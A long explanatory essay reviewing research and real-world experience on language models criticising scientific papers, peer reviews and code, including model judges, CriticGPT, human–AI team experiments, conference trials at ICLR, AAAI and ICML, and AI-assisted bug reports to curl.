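GPT-5.4 was much more lenient with the models' objections than with people's, whether or not the scientists had found them useful. Each group had several hundred objections, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But technical wording may not be the cause. Every model objection came with quotations and comments in a fixed format, while people wrote as they pleased, and that format may have made GPT-5.4 more lenient. The filter also judged significance and evidence, so the gap may not come from its verdicts on correctness.

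As a filter for machine-written reviews, GPT-5.4 raised the share of objections that were useful by only four percentage points, and it discarded about a fifth of the useful ones. It improved the human reviews more, but discarded about two in five of their useful objections. No judge could have matched the scientists' ratings closely, since two scientists gave the same significance rating only 59.9% of the time. A journal using the filter would still lose useful objections, however. Filtering three human reviews reduced the number of useful objections that only one reviewer had raised from 3.9 per paper to 1.9.

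GPT-5.4's earlier verdicts also influenced its later ones. The human reviews of one paper, about a silicon light source, seemed to include objections to a different paper, about biosensors. After GPT-5.4 had dismissed several of these as irrelevant, it dismissed others that really were about the light source, such as one about how silicon carries away heat. Anyone using a model to judge a list of objections would do better to submit each one in a separate conversation. Kim and colleagues also recommend splitting a multi-part objection into single claims and checking each one. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) has data suited to this approach, with 1,748 labelled premises from 657 points in conference reviews.

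### Benchmark scores that depend on a model judge

Kim and colleagues turned their data into PeerReview Bench, which scores new AI reviewers without further work by scientists. Its recall is the share of useful human objections that a reviewer also raises, and a model decides which objections match. Its precision is the share of the reviewer's own objections that a model judge passes on all three tests. Three reviewers have both kinds of precision score, one from the scientists and one from the model judge:

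| Reviewer | Passed by scientists | Passed by model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The reviewers rank in the same order, but the gap between the best and the worst grows from 10 points to 36. The benchmark leaves out four of the 82 papers and uses a newer version of the agent software, so the objections may not be identical. These differences seem unlikely to explain why one reviewer's score rose by 29 points and another's by only 3.

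A little algebra shows what a lenient judge does to such a score. If p is the true share of objections that deserve to pass, a the chance that the judge passes one of those, and b the chance that it passes one of the others, then

measured precision = pa + (1 − p)b.

With the rates from GPT-5.4's filtering of machine-written reviews (a = 0.79, b = 0.67), a poor reviewer with p = 0.2 would score 69% and an excellent one with p = 0.8 would score 77%, so the score would hardly depend on the quality of the reviews. One can solve the formula for p, as Kim and colleagues did for their counts of similar objections, but when a and b are this close, a one-point error in the measured score shifts the estimate of p by about eight points.

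Under those rates, every score would also have to fall between 67% and 79%. The scores range from 53% to 89%, so if the benchmark's judge behaves like the filter, it must be more lenient with some reviewers than with others. Kim and colleagues urge caution when the judge and the reviewer belong to the same model family. When GPT-5.4 judged GPT-5.2's objections, it agreed with the first scientist about correctness more often than it did for models' objections in general (90.0% against 85.3%), but less often about significance.

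GPT-5.4 had a pass rate of about 95% as a reviewer when it could raise fifteen objections. That is one of these model-judged scores, so it can't be compared with the 60% that scientists gave GPT-5.2.

### Making models argue over each objection

An older collection contains many more invalid criticisms. For *ReviewCritique* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing at a conference, labelled each segment of the reviews of 100 papers. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the area chairs marked 1,374 segments valid and 364 invalid. A judge that accepted every segment would still be right 79% of the time, but 364 invalid segments allow a much more precise estimate of how often a judge rejects invalid criticism than the 36 in the newer collection.

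Zou and colleagues used the collection to test DIAGPaper, a reviewing system that checks its own objections. One agent reads the paper and writes questions suited to it, such as whether the results include error margins. A separate reviewer agent looks for weaknesses under each question. An author agent then defends the paper against each weakness for up to three rounds, citing passages from the paper. The system combines ratings of each objection's validity and evidence into one score and drops objections that score below 0.4. It ranks the remaining objections, giving more weight to types of weakness that appear often in conference meta-reviews relative to individual reviews.

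For a paper on language models for antibodies, the reviewer agents raised 36 objections, and 14 survived. One of the objections that failed was that the researchers hadn't tried other ways of training their model. The author agent pointed to the paper's reasons for its training method and argued that leaving out some alternatives isn't a design flaw. The objection scored 0.32. Across all papers, about 40% of the objections survived.

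The filter discards 60% of the objections, but Zou and colleagues don't count how many of those were valid. Their main evidence is how closely the surviving objections match the valid human criticisms in *ReviewCritique*. On a scale that combines precision and recall, DIAGPaper scored 50.2 with the author agent and 45.2 without it, a larger drop than from removing any other part. The argument therefore seems to help, but a valid objection that no human reviewer raised would lower the score.

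The evidence that DIAGPaper avoids invalid objections is weaker. Zou and colleagues measured how closely its output resembled the invalid human criticisms, then divided this by the product of its precision and recall on the valid ones. The division is meant to penalise systems that avoid known mistakes only by writing gibberish. Lower scores are better, and DIAGPaper scored 14.9 against 18.8 for GPT-4o alone. Undoing the division gives DIAGPaper a raw score of about 40, against 41.1 for GPT-4o. DIAGPaper therefore resembled the invalid criticisms about as much as GPT-4o did, and nearly all of its advantage comes from matching more of the valid ones.

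Three doctoral students also checked 50 objections from five systems that didn't match any human criticism well. They judged 88.9% of DIAGPaper's to be valid, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's. But Reviewer2, an older system with no author agent to contest the objections, also reached 88.9%. An average of ten objections per system is too few to show whether contesting them makes a difference.

DIAGPaper's remaining mistakes suggest that this kind of argument can't catch objections that are factually plausible but ask for something unreasonable, such as large extra experiments outside the paper's scope. These objections accounted for 71.4% of the remaining mistakes. The author agent can search the paper for an answer to an objection, but the paper seldom states how much a field expects of its authors. GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN experiment had the same problem.

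### What the judge has to see

King and Worthington's judges compared reviews without seeing the papers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work for a company called Hosho, measured how much worse judges do when they can't see the source. Their judges assessed answers and summaries rather than objections, but the task is similar because each judge had to decide whether a claim agreed with a source.

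In one example, a user asked an AI system what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say, but one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply's careful wording gave no sign of the error, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The judge caught the error when it also saw the passages.

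On a collection of claims labelled as supported or unsupported, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Having the source made much more difference than the choice of judge, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. For someone checking an objection, giving a cheap model the relevant pages should therefore help more than asking an expensive one to answer from memory.

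With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges kept 98% of the recall they had with all of it. They lost two to five points when the source was mixed in with ten irrelevant documents. Requiring a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In another test, a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9.

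These savings may not carry over to every objection. A short extract is enough to check whether two known passages in a paper contradict each other. But the judge needs every part where a correction could appear, including the supplementary files, to check an objection that the paper never mentions one. An extract chosen for its similarity to the objection might leave out the paragraph that refutes it.

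Revising an answer using feedback from a judge that lacks information about the task can be worse than having no judge. In a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't been given the instructions, they met 70%, and each further round made them worse. Revising the first answers without any feedback raised the figure to 87%, and revising them with an accurate list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%, so a second attempt alone would account for about half of the gain. A judge given the user's request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much harm as the one given neither.

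## Experiments on people who work with model criticism

A person can take the place of the model judge and decide which objections to act on, which is how most people already use model criticism. To find out what the person contributes, an experiment has to test the same items with the person alone, the model alone, and both together. Comparing the pair's results with the person's shows how much the criticism helped, and comparing them with the model's shows how much the person added. Many studies make only the first comparison, and someone who simply copied a good model would do well on it.

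The arithmetic of self-critique also applies when a person decides whether to keep or reverse a model's yes-or-no verdicts. If the model is right 75% of the time, the person improves on its accuracy only if they reverse wrong verdicts at more than three times the rate at which they reverse right ones.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran one of the first experiments comparing people who worked alone with people who worked with model criticism. Contractors read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many flaws as they could. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them. They could adopt a criticism with a click and then edit it.

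Contractors found about 50% more flaws with the model's help. They found fault with 54% of model-written summaries on their own and 78% with help. Most of the objections they submitted with help came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, because people can adopt invalid objections. To check, the researchers had contractors write misleading summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. The writers then judged the objections other contractors raised.

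| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The criticism helped people find more real flaws. But the share of valid objections hardly changed, so the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. That is roughly one extra invalid objection for every two extra valid ones.

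The experiment did not test the model working alone. Contractors who saw up to eight model suggestions submitted about 1.4 objections per misleading summary, so they left most suggestions unused. Nobody rated the unused suggestions, so we can't tell whether the contractors chose well.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

The same models had also learned to answer yes or no to whether a summary contained any flaws, and Saunders and colleagues compared these answers with the models' written criticism. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's yes-or-no score. In the second, the model criticised each summary, and a person judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious the flaw was.

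The model's score led to better choices than its criticisms did, and the difference didn't shrink in larger models. A person who reads only the criticisms may therefore miss useful information in the score. The score also led to better choices on logic puzzles, but the criticisms led to better choices on addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

The score may not always reflect a particular flaw that the model could describe, though. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor's summaries tend to be worse.

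Models that write criticism can also catch errors that models giving a yes-or-no verdict miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained some models to say whether someone had added a bug to a program, and others to write criticism. In the 10% of cases where the best yes-or-no model was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. It can therefore be worth asking a model both whether an answer is wrong and what is wrong with it.

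### CriticGPT

The main critic in that study was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors rated its critiques, and reinforcement learning made highly rated ones more likely.

The researchers tested it on two kinds of known bugs. For the first, contractors added subtle bugs to working answers and explained each one. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The second kind were bugs that ChatGPT had written and a contractor had already caught. These natural bugs were less serious on average and easier for people to spot.

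In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT found a real security hole, since a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. It also criticised the program for opening files only for reading, though the task required nothing more. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the seriousness of its other complaints. Someone using this review would have to recognise that the first objection mattered far more than the rest.

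For the human reviews, the researchers hired contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. In the combined condition, they started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They mainly selected among these comments, often keeping or deleting them but less often rewording them or adding their own. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who had written them.

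CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT without special training. On natural bugs, people paired with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and much more thorough than people alone. People working alone reported the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, CriticGPT alone reported many more, and the pairs fell in between. The people in the pairs evidently removed some of the false alarms without losing many of the real bugs.

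This made little difference to the overall ratings. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and the pairs' reviews to human ones in 60.4%. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that contractors liked the pairs' reviews better than the model's own.

### Choosing between thoroughness and false alarms

The more comments a critic makes, the more bugs it catches and the more it invents. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each program, the system produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

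predicted rating + λ × number of comments.

A separate model predicted how contractors would rate each critique. A larger λ made the system choose longer critiques. Depending on λ, CriticGPT averaged between two and five comments, and at higher settings it caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms.

This is a better test of what the person adds. If people had deleted comments at random, the reviews would have contained fewer false alarms but also fewer real bugs, much as if someone had lowered λ. Instead, for a given rate of false alarms, the pairs wrote more thorough reviews than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. This is good evidence that the contractors could tell some of the invented bugs from the real ones. It doesn't show how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more bug, and the researchers say they don't know the best balance for training models.

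They also tried CriticGPT on answers that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the criticism and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor judged the problem serious enough to substantially lower the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers.

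CriticGPT probably found real faults that people had missed, but the comparison exaggerates its effect. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% isn't restricted in this way. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because of an invalid objection. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor didn't think the criticism had revealed a serious problem.

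### Picking the program that works

Most of these results depend on contractors' opinions of the reviews. McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment with known answers, using difficult problems from programming competitions. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the working one and couldn't run the code. Reading a model's critique of each solution did not significantly improve their choices.

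The critic was an early version and got only one attempt at each review, while the researchers had sampled many answers to find a working solution to each problem. They suspect that this imbalance explains the result, and a stronger critic might have helped. It may also have mattered that the contractors could not run the code, so they had no quick way to confirm a reported bug. A critic whose reviews people rate highly in one setting can still fail to help them find the right answer in another.

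### When the pair beats the better of the two

Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that people often make a good model's results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and both together. The tasks included classifying images and other decisions that had little to do with criticism, but in over 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person saw the system's output and made the final decision, as someone does when accepting or rejecting an objection.

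Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and most used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or produces images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results from 420 papers. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation. A positive figure means the pair did better.

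| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Pair against the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | – |
| Pair against the better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | – |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better at the task than the AI, the pair did better than either alone.

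Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. An AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and 69% accurate with the system's help, four points below the system alone. On the bird pictures, people alone were 81% accurate, and with help they reached 90%, better than either alone.

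Their suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system. This is plausible, but the averages don't test it, since a pair can also gain because the person and the system make different mistakes.

The newer figures need some caution. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a result for the AI system alone. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it will lag behind the newest models. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one use. People often don't know in advance which of the two is better, so choosing the better one may not be possible.

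### How people accept wrong answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what happens when the model knows more than the person. They gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, discussed the question with an OpenAI model from 2023, and then answered again. Each person got four questions, and the model's own answer was right on exactly three.

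People working alone were right 55% of the time, the model 75%, and people who had talked to the model 71%. Talking to the model helped people a lot, but they would have done better by copying its answers.

By the paper's counts, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they ended up with the wrong answer in about 18% of the cases where the model's was right. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, which shows some judgement, but to beat the model's own accuracy of 75% they needed to be more than three times as likely.

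Participants got 72 of the 192 questions right, so the model's mistakes pulled them well below the half expected by chance. Twenty of those successes weren't their own, because the model generated arguments for the right answer during the conversation, although its answer beforehand had been wrong. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions in the model's answers or pieced together the right answer from its replies. This is the kind of checking one would hope for, but it happened in only about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong.

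Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's own answer and did better when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the test for an overall improvement found no significant benefit. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the result for wrong answers, so it needs repeating. Still, asking a model to defend a passage as well as criticise it is an easy precaution.

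The researchers told every participant that the model was right most of the time but not always. Believing this gives people a reason to defer to the model, and may lead them to look mainly for evidence that agrees with it. Because all participants were told the same thing, the experiment can't show how much this belief affected the results.

In a second study, participants read a model's long answers and researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

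### Explanations of different lengths

People can also accept a wrong explanation that contradicts itself. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 working professionals explanations that GPT-5 had written for 15 reasoning questions. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice that the last line didn't follow. The table gives their estimates and the balanced accuracy calculated from them.

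| Length of explanation | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 24.5% | 48% |
| Medium | 81.1% | 54.2% | 68% |
| Long | 79.5% | 30.7% | 55% |

With short explanations, people accepted wrong ones slightly more often than right ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. They did best with medium-length explanations, which Friedman and colleagues see as a possible "sweet spot", but the evidence is weak. The seven wrong explanations were split across three length groups, leaving only two or three in each, so one unusually obvious error could explain much of the better result at medium length. Even the long explanations had at most 150 words.

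The general tendency to accept wrong explanations is better supported, since people did worse on wrong ones at every length. But the experiment had no condition without the model, so we don't know how many questions these people would have got right by themselves.

### Criticism of the person's own reasoning

A model can also criticise the person's reasoning instead of giving its own answer. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built such a system for estimating house prices. It asked people for their reasons, then used a model trained on house prices to look for gaps and conflicts in those reasons. For example, it could ask about a feature of the house that the person had left out.

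Tian and colleagues found that this made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong than more conventional kinds of advice did. But it could also make them more likely to ignore the AI when it was right, and it took more mental effort. The protection against wrong advice mostly helped people who knew the subject better, were very familiar with AI or had more education. Developers face the same trade-off when they train models to resist persuasion, because a model that is harder to mislead can also be harder to correct.

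### What a person needs to judge an objection

Suppose a model raises ten objections to a program, and six are valid. If the invalid ones sound just as convincing, a person who keeps the five most convincing will, on average, keep three valid and two invalid. Precision stays at 60%, and the person has discarded half of the valid objections. A person who tests the program for each alleged bug can do much better, even if they would never have thought of the objections themselves.

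The experiments fit this pattern, although none varied people's ability to check while keeping everything else the same. The reviewers who worked with CriticGPT could run the code, and they removed some of CriticGPT's false alarms. The contractors who had to choose between two programs without running them got no clear benefit from the criticism.

Knowledge of the subject can serve the same purpose. Bowman and colleagues had earlier found that people talking to a model did better than people or the model alone, and they credited the participants' careful questioning. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who asked the model more than once were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That is a sensible way to use a model, but it works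 only while people know things the model doesn't.

People also need to find out whether their past decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answer after each case. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the correct answer, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and correct answers, the estimate was positive (+0.3), but it rests on 24 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. The contrast suggests that explanations are more useful to people who can learn when to believe them. However, no study had compared the same task with and without this feedback, so other differences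 between the studies may explain the result.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge may reject a flawed answer without having found the real flaw. It provides long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban in which experts marked the errors, so that researchers can test whether a judge has found them. On some of these tasks, experts were better than the best models of early 2025 at finding the flaws.

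It is harder to say whether experts can still improve on more recent models, but the scientists' ratings of machine-written reviews of *Nature* papers allow a rough estimate. The agreement figures imply that each scientist rejected about 46 of the 340 objections that two scientists had rated, including 25 that both rejected. If one scientist had deleted the objections they thought incorrect, the other would have accepted about 93% of the remainder, up from 86%. An expert could therefore have removed about half of the objections that a colleague thought incorrect, while also losing about 21 (7%) of those the colleague thought correct.

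## Model criticism in use at conferences, in bug reports and in mathematics

Model criticism at conferences, in software projects and in mathematics often goes through several rounds of sorting. A model may drop some of its own objections, a researcher may forward only the promising ones, and an editor or programmer may then accept a few of those. The share of objections accepted in the end depends on all of these steps.

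### Suggestions to reviewers at ICLR 2025

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report a randomised trial at the 2025 ICLR conference in which a model criticised peer reviews. The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 submissions. The researchers picked about half of the reviews at random, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked these for comments that were vague or unprofessional, or that asked about something the paper already explained, and suggested improvements. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

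The system sorted its suggestions before sending them. Two copies of the model wrote suggestions, a third merged the two lists, a fourth removed anything inaccurate, unclear or petty, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The result then had to pass four automatic tests, which checked that it

- made a constructive suggestion,
- addressed the reviewer,
- did more than repeat the reviewer's words, and
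- followed the format.

After a failure the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. The fourth copy of the model checked whether suggestions were correct, which none of the four tests did. The paper doesn't report how many suggestions that copy removed.

| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Picked to receive suggestions | 22,467 |
| Needed none, according to the system | 2,692 |
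| Suggestions failed the tests | 829 |
| Received suggestions | 18,946 |
| Revised after receiving them | 5,031 |

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the system sent no suggestions for reviews it rated as good enough already. But even if none of those reviewers revised anything, the rate among everyone selected to receive suggestions would be 22.4%, still 13 points above the control group. The suggestions therefore caused many revisions.

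Reviewers took up 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or a little over one in six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did this count. Many reviewers may not have had time for the other suggestions, so the low share doesn't mean those were bad. Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline revised more often than those who submitted late.

A suggestion wasn't necessarily right or helpful just because a reviewer took it up, either. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to give results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The study presents this as a successful correction of an oversight. The reviewer did drop a question that the paper had apparently answered, but nobody assessed whether the new demand was reasonable.

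Another reviewer complained that a paper covered no visual task except image classification. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word.

Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result may not hold for more selective reviewers. The researchers judged how clear, specific and useful the reviews were, but didn't test whether the objections in them were valid.

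The trial therefore gives little evidence about whether the model could recognise an invalid objection. Most suggestions were only requests for reviewers to be more specific. The most relevant suggestions were about misunderstandings, where the paper had already dealt with the reviewer's point, but these were rare because the system had to be certain and quote the relevant passage.

### A model review for every paper at AAAI-26

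AAAI, another large AI conference, had a model criticise the papers themselves. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached the full review stage of the main track. This took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Each review was labelled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation. At least two people also reviewed each paper.

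GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revised it. The model therefore screened its own objections first, but the paper describing this process doesn't report how many it withdrew.

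A smaller model, o4-mini, then checked the reviews for problems such as offensive language or the names of anonymous authors, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The model didn't have the papers, so it couldn't tell whether an objection was valid. The organisers also inspected the early output before processing the remaining papers, but they didn't publish a count of valid and invalid objections. The authors, the human reviewers and the senior committee members who chose which papers to accept had to do the rest of the work of separating valid objections from invalid ones.

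In a survey, these groups rated how far they agreed with statements about a review, on a scale from −2 to 2. There were 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. The table shows how far the average for AI reviews differed from the average for human reviews.

| Statement about the review | Difference | Which reviews did better |
|---|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 | AI |
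| It raised points I had not considered | 0.61 | AI |
| It usefully suggested improvements to the presentation | 0.54 | AI |
| It usefully suggested improvements to the research design | 0.49 | AI |
| It was thorough | 0.48 | AI |
| It overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 | Human |
| It made technical errors of its own | 0.22 | Human |
| Some of its suggestions were wrong or unhelpful | 0.11 | Human |

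The respondents thought the AI reviews found more real errors than the human reviews did, but also contained more mistakes. Both could be true just because the AI reviews had more objections. The respondents judged whole reviews, so the survey can't show what share of the objections was valid. Still, the scientists who rated the reviews of *Nature* papers found a similar pattern.

The averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors gave 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about reviews in general, this alone would make the human reviews look worse. Biswas and colleagues also compared the groups separately and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Participation was voluntary, and the responses cover at most 9% of the AI reviews.

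Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper, which puts a rough limit on how much the objections influenced the committee. Authors may also have used the objections to improve their papers, but the survey didn't measure this.

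The organisers also tested the system on 783 errors that a model had planted in copies of 120 published papers. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for the same model given a single prompt. Another model decided whether a review had identified the planted error. The researchers did not count false alarms.

In this test, the stage that looked for errors about a paper's significance found 82 of the 154 planted ones, but the final reviews mentioned only 69. The model must have found at least 13 of these errors and then left them out. It may have dropped them when it compiled the draft or when it criticised and revised it. An author who received only the final review would not have learned of them.

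The system did well at avoiding a notorious fault of language models, inventing references. The organisers checked 1,356 citations in 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

### Two rules for reviewers at ICML 2026

Comparisons like AAAI's assume that people wrote the human reviews, which is no longer safe to assume. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used a language model to help write their reviews, and the models have improved a great deal since.

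ICML, a leading machine learning conference, responded in 2026 with two sets of rules. Under Policy A, reviewers could not use language models at any stage, apart from unintended use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let them use models for some purposes, such as understanding a paper. ICML's *LLM Policy* explains that the organisers wanted to accommodate reviewers who already work with AI while respecting authors who don't want their papers given to a model.

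The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because some reviewers who had also submitted papers broke the review rules they had agreed to. The announcement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026), gives the number of these reviewers as 398, while another version of the post by Shah and colleagues gives 506.

These figures count only the violations that the organisers detected, and they do not measure the quality of the reviews. A reviewer who asked a model for twenty objections, checked each against the paper and kept the three valid ones would have broken Policy A, and so would one who pasted in all twenty and left the authors to sort them. To find out how much its reviewers contribute, a conference would need to see the model's original list as well as the finished review.

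### False reports to curl

People can check objections to software more reliably, because they can often run the program and see whether the alleged fault occurs. The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written for years about the security reports that outsiders send when they believe they have found a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could exploit.

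In April 2019, curl started a lasting programme that rewarded people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Language models later made it easy to produce a plausible report without finding a vulnerability. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) described how worthless machine-written reports were exhausting the project. According to Manual do Usuário, a Brazilian technology blog, he said at one point that curl had yet to see a valid report made with AI's help.

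People submitted these reports with little or no sorting, which left all of the sorting to curl's maintainers. Stenberg tried to shift some of that work back to the reporters. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he said in a talk in early 2026 that he had added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He also tried banning people, but they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little.

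A person who sorts the results can get much more out of the same kind of tool. In 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a large batch of valid reports, which he had produced with AI-based analysis tools and sorted himself. Rogers thought curl's later decision to stop paying rewards was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. That article called the vast majority of AI-generated reports to curl "pure nonsense", but *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, which quotes from it, adds that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

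Companies were finding real faults too. AISLE, which sells AI security tools, says that its agents discovered five vulnerabilities that received official catalogue numbers, and that curl now uses its system. AISLE has an obvious interest in making these claims, but its co-founder Stanislav Fort reasonably argues that wide access to models lowered the quality of the typical report and raised the quality of the best ones.

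Rogers's judgement may explain only part of the difference between his reports and the nonsense others sent, because he may also have used better tools. The reports that reached curl don't include the ones he discarded, so we can't tell from them how much he filtered out. If his tools produced ten false findings for each valid one, he supplied most of the judgement, but if they produced only one false finding for each valid one, the tools deserve more of the credit.

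### More reports, and better ones

Curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports were no longer a problem. Maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024, and many more of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs than before. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use.

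Better models are a likely reason for the improvement Stenberg (2026) describes in *curl up 2026 summary*, which began around March. But the project had made two other changes shortly before then. It had stopped offering a reward, so people had less reason to send in guesses, and it had moved its reports from HackerOne, a service that handles them, to GitHub and back again.

Curl's own changes probably don't explain the whole trend. In what Stenberg calls an unscientific poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen it too. Those projects are unlikely to have all changed their reward schemes at the same time.

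Good reports still take work to check. Willison (2026), a programmer, quoted Stenberg on his blog in May as saying that curl now received more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At one report a day, a confirmation rate of 15.5% would give about 57 vulnerabilities a year and about 308 other reports. A maintainer has to read all of them carefully, since nobody knows beforehand which ones describe real vulnerabilities.

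The same month, Anthropic's model Mythos analysed 178,000 lines of curl's code, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The curl team examined five claimed vulnerabilities from the scan and confirmed one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. Someone who had only the code might well have believed those three, which someone who knew the documentation could dismiss quickly.

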